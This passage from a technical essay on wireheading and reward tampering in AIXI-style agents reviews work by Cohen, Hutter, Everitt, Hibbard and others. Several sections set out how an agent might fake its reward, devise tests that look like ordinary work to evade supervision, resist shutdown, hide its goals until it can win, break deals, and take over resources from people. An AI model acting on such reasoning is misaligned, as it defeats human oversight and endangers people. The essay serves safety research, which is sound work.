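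Under the ignorance reading, the agent assumes a reward of 1, the lowest possible, at every step after the output ends. Always choosing the risky action is then worth 4/3, and the agent prefers it. The table shows what happens when designers subtract a constant from both rewards.

| Safe and risky reward | Death: always safe | Death: always risky | Ignorance: always safe | Ignorance: always risky |
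|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 4/3 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| −2 and −1 | −2 | −1/3 | −2 | −5/3 |

If the agent reads the shortfall as death, it switches from the safe policy to the risky one as the rewards fall. If it reads the shortfall as ignorance, the risky policy is always better by ⅓, because the assumed worst case moves with the scale. The odd dependence on the reward range therefore comes from the death reading. But under the ignorance reading, the agent has no special aversion to an ending, since it regards the end of its predictions as no worse than the worst life it could lead.

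Under the ignorance reading, if the utility function is suitable and never negative, an algorithm can also approximate a policy's value from below and converge to it. Under the death reading with negative rewards, no such algorithm exists in general. Wyeth and Hutter add that this mathematical advantage of the ignorance reading doesn't directly improve the known methods for approximating AIXI.

Their extension of AIXI to general utility functions also lets designers handle death more directly. Under the death reading, designers must assign a utility to every history that stops, as well as to those that go on for ever. They can therefore choose the utility of an ending, instead of leaving it at 0 because of how the rewards are scaled.

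Wyeth and Hutter leave open which reading is right. Ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst, and they suggest that it might be better to redistribute the missing weight in a principled way. The best-known method, Solomonoff normalisation, ignores the programs that have stopped producing output and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to 1. In the perilous environment this makes the risky policy worth 2, because the agent no longer gives any weight to the danger.

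They also know of no strong argument that the shortfall tends to match a real chance of death. A program that simulates the robot's workshop might stop producing output when somebody unplugs the robot, or it might just as well keep producing black pictures with a reward of 0, or of 1. AIXI's prior includes all of these programs and gives the most weight to the shortest, so its attitude to being switched off depends partly on their lengths.

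## Would the agent act against the people who supply the reward?

People can switch off a robot, repair its sensors or change how they reward it, so an agent that tampers with its reward has a reason to care what they do. The 2011 delusion box setup gave the agent little reason for conflict with people. The inner environment couldn't read the program in the box, and Ring and Orseau wrote that their first agents, which couldn't be modified, had "nothing to lose" by using it. Even when the environment could rewrite the agent's program, it couldn't take the box away.

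In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (AI Magazine, 2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne place the means of tampering in a world that people also control. They argue that a sufficiently advanced reward-seeker would probably discover that it can tamper with its reward, and would then compete with people for the resources to keep doing so. Cohen explains the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

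### A box that is always right

The argument starts with a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be, on a scale from 0 to 1. The box is never wrong, so the designers don't have to worry about writing a bad reward rule. They point a camera at the box, a program reads the number in the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward. They hope the agent will learn which actions raise the number, and so improve the world.

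As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, the agent's history fits two hypotheses equally well. Its reward could be the number the box displays or the number the camera records. Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models, respectively. For a universal agent, each hypothesis is a group of programs, and ordinary experience cannot shift weight from one group to the other because both predict the same rewards.

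The reward could be located at the camera, but it could also be the number sent down the wire or the number in the computer's memory. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, which Cohen and Hutter wrote earlier with Badri Vellambi, raises a version of the same problem. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the paper's agent cannot tell from past data whether its reward is the one a human operator gives or the one the computer has stored.

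### Why would the agent run a test?

If the box hypothesis is true, the agent can raise its reward only by improving the world. If the camera hypothesis is true, it can also raise its reward by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the lens. Trying this once would show the agent which hypothesis is true.

Suppose the box shows 0.6 and would keep showing 0.6 if the agent worked honestly. Let *p* be the agent's probability for the camera hypothesis, *n* the number of steps left after the test, and *c* the reward it gives up by running the test. If the camera hypothesis is true, the agent gains 0.4 at every later step. By the same reasoning as for a cheap trial of the delusion box, the test is worthwhile when

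$$0.4\,p\,n > c$$

If the test costs one unit of reward and 1,000 steps remain, the agent runs it when *p* is above 0.25%. If only five steps remain, *p* must be above 50%. Cohen gives an extreme case in which one hypothesis is a billion times likelier than the other and the agent cares only about its next five rewards. The expected gain is then about two billionths of a unit, so the agent shouldn't run the test.

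In the test, the paper shows 1 and the box shows 0.6, so the camera transmits a 1. The agent receives a reward of 1 and discards the programs that predicted 0.6. No test can give the opposite result, because a change on the box affects the reward only if the camera sees it. An accident could have the same effect as a deliberate test. If the reading program once mistook a 3 for an 8, the reward would be based on the 8, and an agent that also knew the true number would learn that the box hypothesis was wrong.

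Ring and Orseau assumed that their agent had already learned enough about the box to use it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne explain how an agent would learn that it can tamper. Their explanation doesn't apply to every universal agent, because one with a dogmatic prior against unusual actions would never hold up the paper to find out.

### From the paper to the fortress

Once the agent has discarded the box hypothesis, it aims to keep a 1 in front of the camera for its whole horizon. The sheet of paper is a poor way to do this, because people might remove it or switch the agent off. The podcast's hosts suggested that the agent could more easily alter its memory so that its reward always read as the maximum. Cohen replied that it would still expect people to shut it down the next day, so it would have to stop them too. It would have to protect whatever delivers its reward, just as the reward-seeker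 protects its program in order to keep using its delusion box.

In their summary of the paper in The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter also mention asteroids and cosmic rays as threats to the camera, and argue that more energy can always reduce the risk of damage. The agent would therefore compete with people "for every joule of usable energy on Earth" to build a fortress around its camera, while people need some of that energy to grow food.

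An agent that is already almost sure of its reward would still do this. Cohen's example is an agent that can raise its probability of getting maximum reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. If failure means no reward at all, the improvement is worth about 0.9 years of maximum reward on average. The agent's equations don't penalize using energy, so it has no reason to forgo the improvement unless the attempt would put more reward at risk.

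The paper's first four assumptions lead to the test, and the last two lead from the test to conflict. The table lists them as Cohen explained them on the podcast, along with cases where each might fail.

| | Assumption | Step it supports | Where it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An advanced agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people would | The agent thinks of the camera hypothesis | A narrow agent that never has to work out its goal as it goes |
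| 2 | It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | It is willing to test | An agent that avoids unfamiliar actions by design |
| 3 | It has no large initial bias towards the intended hypothesis | *p* is high enough to justify a test | A program that only plays chess |
| 4 | Testing costs little | *c* is low enough to justify a test | An agent with a very short horizon |
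| 5 | Its actions are varied enough that some plan would secure its reward by taking power, and it would find such a plan | It tries to control the threats to its reward | An agent in a sealed room |
| 6 | An advanced agent is likely to beat a less capable one in any game that can be won | People fail to stop it | A world with equally capable machines on people's side |

Cohen defends the first assumption with the example of an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, 50 times each. To do well, it has to guess early what earns points in each game and then check its guesses. Cohen also argues that advanced agents would fail at certain tasks if they didn't test rival explanations of what leads to reinforcement.

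In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, disputes that such an agent must want reward at all. His objection concerns agents that developers shape by training. AIXI maximises reward by definition, so the objection doesn't affect the argument about universal agents. Cohen replies that any agent that has to learn its goal as it goes must treat some observation as evidence about that goal, and could then interfere with that observation, whether or not anyone calls it reward.

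### Can designers make the agent trust the box?

The third assumption fails for a program that plays only chess. The hypothesis that reward comes from winning is much simpler than the hypothesis that a computer on some planet simulates the game and gives reward when it registers a win. If the second hypothesis takes 10 more bits to write, a universal agent starts by giving it about a thousandth of the weight of the first. With the numbers used above, the agent would test it only if it had more than about 2,600 steps left. If the difference were 100 bits, the agent would need more than 10³⁰ steps.

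This protection weakens as the agent's work becomes more general. An agent that has to understand cameras and computers to do its job already has a detailed model of them. It can represent the camera hypothesis by reading the reward from a different part of that model, which takes few extra bits. Cohen therefore thinks the bias towards the intended hypothesis will be small in the most capable agents.

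Designers could try to create a bias through training, by holding up false numbers themselves and pressing a button to tell the agent that these rewards don't count. But the agent can still explain everything by assuming that its reward is whatever the camera sees, except when somebody presses the button. Cohen accepts that many such moves might make the camera hypothesis complicated enough for the agent to ignore, and would like researchers to study this. The exceptions may not add much complexity, though, because a single short clause, such as "except when the designers cancel the reward", could cover all of them.

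If designers managed to make the agent certain of the box hypothesis, it would try to improve the world, since the box is always accurate. Cohen adds that it might still seek power to make sure everything went well. If the reward instead came from a person typing in how satisfied they were, an agent that believed the intended hypothesis would have a reason not to seize power, because the person might not be satisfied with that.

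### What if the test is dangerous?

Cohen thinks that a brilliant agent could usually find a cheap test. But the cost of a test includes the chance that people notice it and switch the agent off, and a longer horizon doesn't make that risk easier to accept. Let *s* be the probability of being switched off after the test, and suppose the agent gets nothing from then on. If *n* is so large that the lost time hardly matters, the agent tests only when

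$$(1-s)(0.6 + 0.4p) > 0.6$$

The number of steps cancels out, because a longer future raises the loss as much as the gain. An agent that gives the camera hypothesis a 50% probability accepts a risk of up to 25%, but one that gives it 1% accepts only about 0.7%. Close supervision could therefore stop an agent with a small *p* from running an obvious test, however long its horizon. The agent could still learn through an accident or devise a test that looked like ordinary work.

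Designers could also build an agent that doesn't plan in the way the second assumption requires. Cohen says he has designed one, and the pessimistic agent he describes later in the interview seems to fit. This agent keeps all the models of the world that explain its past reasonably well. It judges each plan by the model that predicts the worst result, and chooses the plan whose worst result is best. Holding up a sheet of paper is new to it, so at least one of its models will probably predict a bad result. When every plan looks bad, the agent asks a human mentor to act for it, and over time it learns that the mentor's actions are safe.

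Such an agent would eventually earn at least as much reward as its mentor, and Cohen expects it to do better. How much better depends on how pessimistic its designers make it, because the caution that keeps it from running the test also keeps it from trying useful new ideas.

### Short horizons and sealed rooms

An agent that cares only about its next few rewards has much less reason to enter a long struggle with people to secure them. Cohen regards short horizons as a real exception to the argument, and finds it hard to imagine an agent taking over the world to improve its rewards over the next hour. But a short horizon doesn't prevent tampering that raises reward immediately, as Africa and Ting's lemma shows.

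The length of the horizon has to be secure too. If the agent's hour ends when a clock sends a signal, and the agent can stop the clock, it can collect reward for much longer than an hour. Cohen points out that designers should therefore ask how long the agent would need to break the clock, which may be much less time than it would need to seize power.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes an agent, BoMAI, that maximises its reward only for the current episode. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It can only display text to the operator, who types replies and rewards. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining rewards in it are 0. Anything BoMAI persuades the operator to do outside happens after the episode's rewards are fixed, so gaining power in the outside world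 can't increase the reward it maximises.

This plan could fail if BoMAI believes the second hypothesis, that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory. It could then trick the operator into starting some process outside the room that later changes the stored rewards for the finished episode. Keeping the agent from affecting the outside world during an episode is not enough if its beliefs give it a reason to affect the world afterwards.

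Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter deal with this through the prior. A model in which reward depends on outside events has to simulate those events to output the reward, which should take more memory than simulating the room alone. They multiply each model's weight by a number β, between 0 and 1, for every cell of memory it uses during an episode. If β is ½, a model that needs 20 extra cells has its weight cut by a factor of about a million. They proved that as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with harmless models approaches 1.

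The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate harmful model needs more memory than the true one. The evidence for this is indirect. Among the better programs on a public leaderboard for reinforcement learning, memory use rose with the size of the environment. The guarantee also applies only in the long run, so it doesn't cover the models BoMAI uses while it is still learning.

Limiting an agent to text without sealing the room is a much weaker safeguard. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that someone could now lead an organisation entirely remotely, and that even an AI confined to an isolated computer can act through its operators. Cohen accepts that isolation limits the agent's usefulness, since the operator has to understand an idea before anyone outside can benefit from it.

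### Would the agent accept a deal?

People might avoid the conflict by giving the agent what it wants. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* argues that developers should consider satisfying an AI's unintended preferences when doing so takes few resources, such as a wish for a high score from a grader, because refusing needlessly makes a cooperative situation adversarial. Maximum reward takes almost no resources to provide, but Cohen's agent also wants certainty that the reward will continue.

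Suppose people promise the agent maximum reward forever, and it thinks there is a 2% chance that they will break the promise. If it thinks that an attempt to seize power would have a 10% chance of failing, and that a broken promise or a failed attempt would cost it everything, it accepts the deal. If it later becomes capable enough to reduce its risk of failure to 1%, it breaks the deal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* makes the same point about agents that want to preserve themselves, and adds that an agent too weak to win would have a reason to hide its goals until it could win.

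*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) identifies a gap in arguments of this type. Avoiding shutdown would lead to catastrophe if agents saw the complete disempowerment of humanity as necessary to prevent shutdown, but less drastic measures, such as backup copies and a guarded building, might remove most of the risk. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument requires only that complete disempowerment be slightly safer for the agent than every alternative. But this makes their conclusion depend on very small differences in probability. An agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing a war would leave people alone if a quiet arrangement with them carried a risk of 1 in 20,000. The fifth and sixth assumptions make a victory likely, but don't show that fighting is always the safer choice.

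People could also build other machines to guard against the agent. Cohen answers that if those guards are reward-seekers with long horizons, the first four assumptions apply to them too. The more advanced agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse. Two equally capable agents would also benefit from cooperating, since protection against a comet would help both. Designers could reward one agent for thwarting the other, but Cohen considers this unstable because either might gain an advantage. This reply doesn't cover a guard that isn't a reward-seeker, or one that can't take control of its own reward.

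Wyeth and Hutter take the 2022 argument as a reason to study agents with other utility functions. They write that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense "no matter what form of rewards they might choose to administer". This claim is broader than the six assumptions support, since Cohen says the third can hold for one way of giving reward and fail for another.

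## Can a utility function about the world keep the agent out of the box?

An agent that maximises reward has a reason to take over whatever delivers its reward. Several researchers have therefore tried to make the agent's utility depend on the state of the world instead of on a signal. One of the earliest proposals, Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011), appeared in the same conference volume as the delusion box. Dewey argued that reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is reward itself. People have other goals, so a very capable agent of this kind would often work against them.

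Designers could instead give the agent a utility function over whole histories of actions and observations. Ring and Orseau's equations already allow this, but their reward-seeker and goal-seeker use only the observations. A utility function that also uses the actions can give a low score to any history in which a spotless picture follows a command to the delusion box. But this form doesn't by itself keep the agent out of the box, because it can describe any agent, including one that uses the box. For example, a utility function that assigns 1 to histories in which the agent does what AIXI would do, and 0 to all others, produces AIXI's behaviour.

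### Learning the utility function from evidence

Nobody can write down a score for every possible history, so Dewey proposed a value learner, which starts out unsure of its utility function and treats its experience as evidence about it. If $h_m$ is a complete history up to the end of the agent's life, the value of action *a* after history *h* is

$$\sum_{h_m} P(h_m \mid ha) \sum_{U} P(U \mid h_m)\, U(h_m)$$

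The first probability is the agent's forecast of how its life will go. The second is the agent's degree of belief that *U* is the right utility function, given everything that happens in that life.

*Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post on Dewey's design, gives the example of a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to a customer who is either at home or at the office. Suppose the two places are equally likely, a correct delivery is worth 1, and phoning to find out where the customer is reduces utility by 0.1. The drone's expected utility is 0.5 without the call and 0.9 with it, because after the call it will know where to go. But the drone only calculates 0.9 if it scores each future by the beliefs it would hold in that future. If it used its present beliefs, either destination would still be worth 0.5 after the call, so the call would appear to lower its expected utility by 0.1.

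The post also points out that the inner sum is a fixed function of the history. A value learner is therefore an agent with one complicated utility function over histories, and the designers' task is now to decide what counts as evidence.

A bad rule for interpreting evidence gives the agent a new way to delude itself. Armstrong (2015) calls this manipulating the value selection process in *Motivated Value Selection*. Suppose a correct home delivery is worth 1 and a correct office delivery 0.5. The drone can ask a neutral question, which always gets a true answer, or a leading question. Customers at the office also answer "home" to the leading question 80% of the time. If the rule takes every answer at face value, the neutral question has an expected value of 0.75 and the leading one 0.95, so the drone asks the leading one. If the rule allows for how the drone asked, an answer of "home" to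 the leading question raises the probability of home only from 50% to about 56%. The leading question's expected value then falls to 0.55, and the drone asks the neutral one.

Under the second rule, the drone's average belief after asking any question equals its belief before asking, so it can't expect any question to make the more valuable goal more likely. Armstrong reports that the problem can be fully solved for agents that assign probabilities to utility functions.

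### Utility computed from a learned model

Hibbard's model-based utility function deals with the delusion box more directly. Hibbard starts from the observation that people care about things they cannot see. His dogs are out of sight, but he judges from a mental model that they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. Like the delusion box, a film on television replaces his observations with false ones, but he knows that it is make-believe, so it doesn't change his model of the real world.

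The agent copies this in two steps. It first infers a model of its environment from its history. Instead of keeping every program that fits, as a universal agent does, it picks the single most probable one, and this program may include chance events:

$$q_0 = \lambda(h) := \arg\max_{q} P(h \mid q)\, \rho(q)$$

Suppose an agent has seen eight 1s and two 0s. A program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 gives this history a probability of about 0.0067, and a fair coin gives it about 0.00098. Even if the first program is two bits longer, which cuts its prior weight to a quarter of the coin's, it remains the better explanation.

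In the second step, the agent computes utility from the model's internal states. The model rarely determines these states completely, so the agent averages over the possible sequences of states *z*:

$$u(h) := \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q_0)\, u_{q_0}(h, z)$$

For a cleaning robot whose utility is 1 when the floor is clean and 0 when it isn't, this average is the probability that the floor is clean. Suppose the robot tells its delusion box to output a spotless picture. Because its history contains that command, its model predicts a spotless picture whatever the state of the floor. The picture is therefore not evidence that the floor is clean, and the average does not change.

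The agent can't start with this utility function, because it has no model yet. Hibbard gives it a training utility function that makes it learn about its environment until some step *M*, when it switches to the model-based one.

### A variable the agent cannot see

Hibbard shows how this works in two small worlds. In the first, the environment has three variables, *s*, *r* and *v*, each of which is 0 or 1. The agent normally sees *s* and *v* but never *r*. At each step it guesses the value of *r*, and its utility is 1 if the guess is right. It also has a delusion box that lets it replace what it sees with any values it chooses. The agent's actions do not affect the three variables.

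At each step, *r* takes the previous value of *s*, and *v* takes the previous value of *r*. The new *s* is 1 if exactly one of the previous *r* and *v* was 1, and otherwise 0. With probability 0.01, *s* takes the opposite value instead. Without such a break, the variables repeat a cycle of seven steps:

| Step | *s* (visible) | *r* (hidden) | *v* (visible) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
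| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent can work out that a hidden variable exists. The two visible variables have only four combinations, too few to keep track of a cycle of seven. When the agent switches the box on for a few steps and then off again, the cycle usually resumes at the point it would have reached with the box off, so something outside the agent's observations must be keeping track of it. Hibbard also wrote a program that tested 1,458 simple sets of rules, and only the true rules reproduced the visible sequence. He argues that the agent is therefore very likely to learn the right model, but he doesn't prove it, because a run of coincidences could always mislead the agent.

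If the agent's probability that *r* is 1 is *p*, its best guess has an expected utility of *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger. To do well it must keep *p* close to 0 or 1, so it needs to watch *s*. Since *r* is always the previous value of *s*, watching *s* lets it guess right every time.

If the agent switches on the box, it has to guess by extrapolating from the last values it saw, and random breaks make the guess less and less reliable. By Hibbard's rules, four of every seven blind steps bring a possible break that affects the guess, and the guess is wrong if an odd number of these breaks have happened. With *k* such possible breaks, the guess is right with probability (1 + 0.98ᵏ)/2. This is 99% after one blind step, 96% after 7, 72% after 70 and practically 50% after 700. The agent loses 0.01 of utility from even a single blind step and gains nothing, so it leaves the box off (Hibbard's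 Proposition 3).

### A variable the agent can see

In the second world, the agent has to predict a variable *s* that it normally observes directly. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a random value, which may be the same as before. The agent's utility is 1 when its guess from the previous step matches *s*.

An agent that watches *s* knows its value on three of every four steps and has to guess on the fourth, when the coin falls. Its average utility is therefore (1 + 1 + 1 + ½)/4 = 0.875. An agent that keeps the box on never learns how any coin fell, so it averages 0.5.

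The comparison reverses if utility depends on the agent's observations instead of on *s*. The agent can then set the box to show whatever it guessed at the previous step, so its guess is right every time.

| Utility is 1 when the guess matches | Average utility if the agent watches | Average utility if the box is always on |
|---|---|---|
| The observation | 0.875 | 1 |
| The variable *s* in the agent's model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

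Once the agent has seen the new value of *s*, the next three observations give it no more information, so it loses nothing by switching the box on for those steps. Hibbard's conclusion that the agent will not delude itself holds for continuous use of the box, but the tie-breaking rule determines whether it uses the box on those three steps. Using it then is harmless, because the agent has no false belief about *s*.

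### How far do the examples generalise?

Hibbard notes that two examples don't prove a claim about a class of agents, and Everitt, Hutter and colleagues make the same criticism in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Hibbard's general explanation is that agents can raise their utility by sharpening the probabilities in their model, which requires accurate observations. This is true of guessing games, where a sharper probability always means a better guess, but not of every goal.

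Suppose the cleaning robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the floor is clean. If it looks, that probability will rise to 1 in 80% of cases and fall to 0 in the other 20%, which still averages 0.8. If it fakes the picture, the probability stays at 0.8. Looking is better only because the robot can then clean up any stain it finds, which brings its utility close to 1. If it couldn't clean, it would have no reason to look or to fake the picture.

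A model-based utility function therefore removes the incentive to fake observations whenever the agent understands that its own command produced them. Its second effect is less general, because it gives the agent a reason to observe the real world only when the agent can use what it learns.

The reason to observe also disappears in a deterministic world that the agent has already learned, as Hibbard acknowledges in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*. If the three-variable cycle never broke, a blind agent could keep predicting it correctly forever. But the agent's model might be wrong, and a blind agent would never find out. A universal agent never becomes quite certain of one program, so it would keep a slight reason to watch as long as watching had no drawback. Hibbard's agent plans with only its single most probable program, so it gives the alternatives no weight.

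The method also needs an accurate model. Hibbard replies that agents with inaccurate models will have much simpler problems than wireheading, just as somebody who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may be shot while drying their hair. That is fair for ordinary mistakes, but a delusion box makes one mistake more serious. A robot that didn't realise its command had altered the picture would take the spotless floor as real and plan to repeat whatever had produced the picture.

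### Will the goal match anything in the model?

The designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they can't refer to the model's variables by name. Hibbard proposes writing a specification, such as "the environment variable that is not observed", and letting the agent match it to something in the model later. For a robot in the real world, specifications might include descriptions, photographs or sounds. Hibbard gives the example of a goal that a certain John Smith is healthy.

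If the three-variable world had no hidden variable, the specification would match nothing, and if it had two, the agent would have to choose between them. Hibbard expects the agent to fail or keep exploring in those cases. The match may also change as the agent revises its model. Hibbard concedes that the method can't work in a completely unknown environment, but expects it to work in the physical world, where designers can make sound assumptions.

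Matching the designers' goal to the wrong thing in the robot's model may be worse than finding no match. If designers specify a clean floor with a set of photographs, the best match in the model might be the picture that comes out of the delusion box. The robot would then have a reason to use the box, even though its utility function is model-based. Cohen's magic box and camera raised the same difficulty.

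Goals that depend on people's opinions have another problem. If the agent's utility were how satisfied people were in some future state of the world, it could raise that utility by changing people to make them easier to satisfy. Hibbard proposes that the agent use its model of each person, as they were when the agent started, to predict how they would rate that future. Changing the real people then has no effect on the ratings.

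### Can the agent edit its beliefs instead?

A robot that gains nothing by falsifying its observations might still gain by falsifying its beliefs. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) describes a robot that receives more reward when it believes its surroundings are tidier. If it can inspect and change its own memory, it could overwrite the stored belief with the most rewarding one. It could also replace the routine that updates its beliefs with one that always produces that belief.

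Whether the robot gains by editing its memory depends on how it scores its plans. Suppose the floor is dirty, ten steps remain and cleaning takes four. The robot can either clean the floor or use the first step to edit its memory.

If the agent plans by adding up the rewards its program will compute from whatever belief is in memory at each step, editing is worth 9 and cleaning is worth 6. If it instead scores each future step by what its present model predicts about the floor, editing is worth 0 and cleaning is still worth 6. The hedonistic and realistic agents differ in the same way, but with utility functions instead of beliefs.

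Hibbard's later definition is of the second kind, because it scores every possible future with the model the agent has learned from its present history. Majha and colleagues' objection therefore applies to designs in which reward depends on the stored belief, and they leave open whether exact Bayesian updating would prevent the tampering. Their experiments tested false rewards and observations but not false beliefs. Hibbard's proof that an agent will keep its utility function doesn't settle the question, because it assumes that nothing in the environment can read or write the agent's program.

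### AIXI with a utility function over programs

Members of the LessWrong forum tried to give AIXI itself a goal in the outside world. In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch replaced AIXI's sum of rewards with a utility function over the whole history, much as Dewey had, and noted that the "really hard question" was how to describe the patterns in the universe that people value.

Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, objected that such a function still takes in only what the agent can see and do. A program *q* and a sequence of actions together determine everything that happens in a world, including what the agent never observes. Mennen therefore moved the sum of rewards inside AIXI's sum over programs and replaced it:

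$$\sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}\,(r_k + \dots + r_m) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}\, u(q,\, a_1 \dots a_m)$$

Both sums run over the programs consistent with the history. Suppose the cleaning robot considers sending a string of symbols, after which it expects to see a spotless floor and a reward of 1. In programs with 90% of the weight, the string sets the delusion box and the floor stays dirty. In the other 10%, the string starts a mop and the floor becomes clean. AIXI values the string at 1 because the reward is the same either way. If Mennen's utility function is 1 for a clean floor and 0 for a dirty one, the string is worth only 0.1, so the robot prefers ordinary cleaning with a 60% chance of success.

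Mennen concluded that this agent is in no danger of wireheading. Heinisch replied in the comments that this is true only if the designers can specify which programs contain delusion boxes. In a follow-up post, *Save the Princess*, Heinisch proves that the two approaches are equally expressive. Averaging Mennen's utilities over the programs consistent with a history gives each history a single score, which was 0.1 in the robot's case. Heinisch also proves that an agent with a well-specified utility function won't build a delusion box unless the same action is useful in likely worlds where it doesn't build one. But the proof assumes that the designers have already identified the worlds where the action builds a box, which is the hardest part of the problem.

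Moving from rewards to general utility functions also raises mathematical problems. de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, showed that under plausible assumptions the expected utility of every policy is undefined if utility has no upper or lower limit. Mennen found a problem even with bounded functions when the agent lives forever. If pressing a button for the first time at step *n* has utility 1 − 1/*n*, and never pressing it has utility 0, waiting one more step is always better, so the agent never presses it and gets 0. Mennen rules out such cases by requiring that if a series of plans comes ever closer to a limiting plan, their utilities approach that plan's utility. Wyeth and Hutter's extension of AIXI covers Mennen's proposal.

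The designers still have to work out how to write *u*. AIXI's programs are unlabeled strings of bits, and they can represent the same kitchen in different ways. One might simulate atoms, another might store a plan of the room, and a third might only generate a sequence of pictures. The utility function has to find the floor in every program, including those nobody has examined, and determine whether it is clean. Hibbard's specifications must do the same, but only for one model at a time.

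A commenter on Heinisch's follow-up post raised a deeper objection. If the real world is at least as complex as the agent, none of the agent's programs simulates it exactly. The agent keeps the approximations that predict its observations well, but these need not be good approximations of what the designers care about. If the robot never looks inside a closed cupboard, the shortest program that predicts its pictures may leave out the inside of the cupboard, even though *u* depends on whether the cupboard is clean.

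## Can the agent learn its designers' goal from a reward it is able to fake?

A utility function about the world removes much of the agent's reason to fake its observations, but somebody has to write that function. Reward is easier to supply, because a person only has to judge the results. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter tried to combine the two in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent, like Dewey's value learner, starts out unsure of its utility function and treats each reward as evidence about it. The agent could fake this evidence by faking its reward, so they also restrict the actions it may take.

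### Reward as evidence

The model covers one action and one reward. The action *a* leads to a state *s*, which describes the whole world, including the agent's own sensors. A principal, the person or program that judges the agent, has the true utility function *u*\*, which the agent does not know. The principal observes the state and gives an inner reward, and the agent receives a possibly altered version of it:

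$$\check r = u^*(s), \qquad r = d_s(\check r)$$

The self-delusion function $d_s$ is part of the state because it describes the condition of the reward sensor. If nobody has tampered with the sensor, $d_s$ passes the inner reward through unchanged. If the agent has set the sensor to report 1 whatever happens, $d_s$ turns every inner reward into 1.

In the paper's chess example, a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A plain reward-maximiser sets its reward sensor to 1 because that guarantees the reward for winning.

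The value-learning agent has two sets of beliefs. The first, *B*, is its forecast: *B*(*s* | *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads to state *s*, and *B*(*r* | *s*) is the probability that the sensor will report *r* there. The second, *C*, concerns the goal. *C*(*u*) is the agent's degree of belief that *u* is the true utility function, and *C*(*r* | *s*) is the total weight of the candidates that give state *s* a utility of *r*. After receiving *r* in state *s*, the agent discards every candidate that gives *s* a different utility and scales up the rest. It values an action by the beliefs it expects to hold afterwards:

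$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{r} B(r \mid s) \sum_{u} C(u \mid s, r)\, u(s)$$

Without a restriction on its actions, this agent goes back to maximising reward. Every candidate utility function consistent with the reward *r* gives the state a utility of *r*, so the last sum equals *r*, and *V*(*a*) is the expected reward.

### Losing on purpose

Everitt and Hutter show what goes wrong in a game that ends in either a draw or a loss. The agent has two candidate utility functions, $u_1$, which is the true one, and $u_2$. A draw is worth 0 under both. A loss is worth −1 under $u_1$ and 1 under $u_2$, as it might be if the designers wanted a child to win. The agent gives $u_1$ a probability of 2/3 and $u_2$ a probability of 1/3. It can choose both the outcome and what its sensor does.

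If the agent loses and leaves the sensor alone, it expects a reward of −1 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3, which averages −1/3. If it loses and sets the sensor to 1, it is certain to receive 1. Since $u_1$ gives a loss −1, receiving 1 makes the agent certain of $u_2$, under which losing is worth 1. The unrestricted agent therefore sets the sensor to 1 and loses on purpose.

The value learner takes the same action as the reward-maximiser, but for a different reason. It tries to reach a state that is good according to the true utility function, but it has found a way to produce evidence for a function that is easier to satisfy, like the drone that prefers a leading question.

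### The consistency condition

The rigged sensor makes the agent's two sets of beliefs disagree. Under *B*, the probability of a reward of 1 after the loss is 1, because the agent knows what it has done to the sensor. Under *C*, the probability is only 1/3, because only $u_2$ assigns a loss a value of 1.

Everitt and Hutter use this mismatch to rule out tampering. They first assume that *B* and *C* agree in every state where the sensor is intact. They then allow the agent to take an action only if the two agree in every state the action might lead to:

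$$B(s \mid a) > 0 \;\Longrightarrow\; B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s) \quad \text{for every } r$$

They call such actions consistency-preserving. The table applies the condition to three of the chess agent's choices.

| Action | Forecast of the sensor's report (*B*) | Report implied by the candidate goals (*C*) | Allowed? | Value to the unrestricted agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw, sensor intact | 0 for certain | 0 for certain | Yes | 0 |
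| Lose, sensor intact | −1 with probability 2/3, 1 with probability 1/3 | −1 with probability 2/3, 1 with probability 1/3 | Yes | −1/3 |
| Lose, sensor set to 1 | 1 for certain | −1 with probability 2/3, 1 with probability 1/3 | No | 1 |

The restricted agent chooses the draw, as its designers would want. To get this result, they only need to be able to query its beliefs for two probabilities and compare them. They don't have to tell it which actions count as tampering, or find where its internal representation of the world records the sensor's condition.

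### Why the agent has no reason to fake the reward

The theorem states that under this restriction the value of an action becomes

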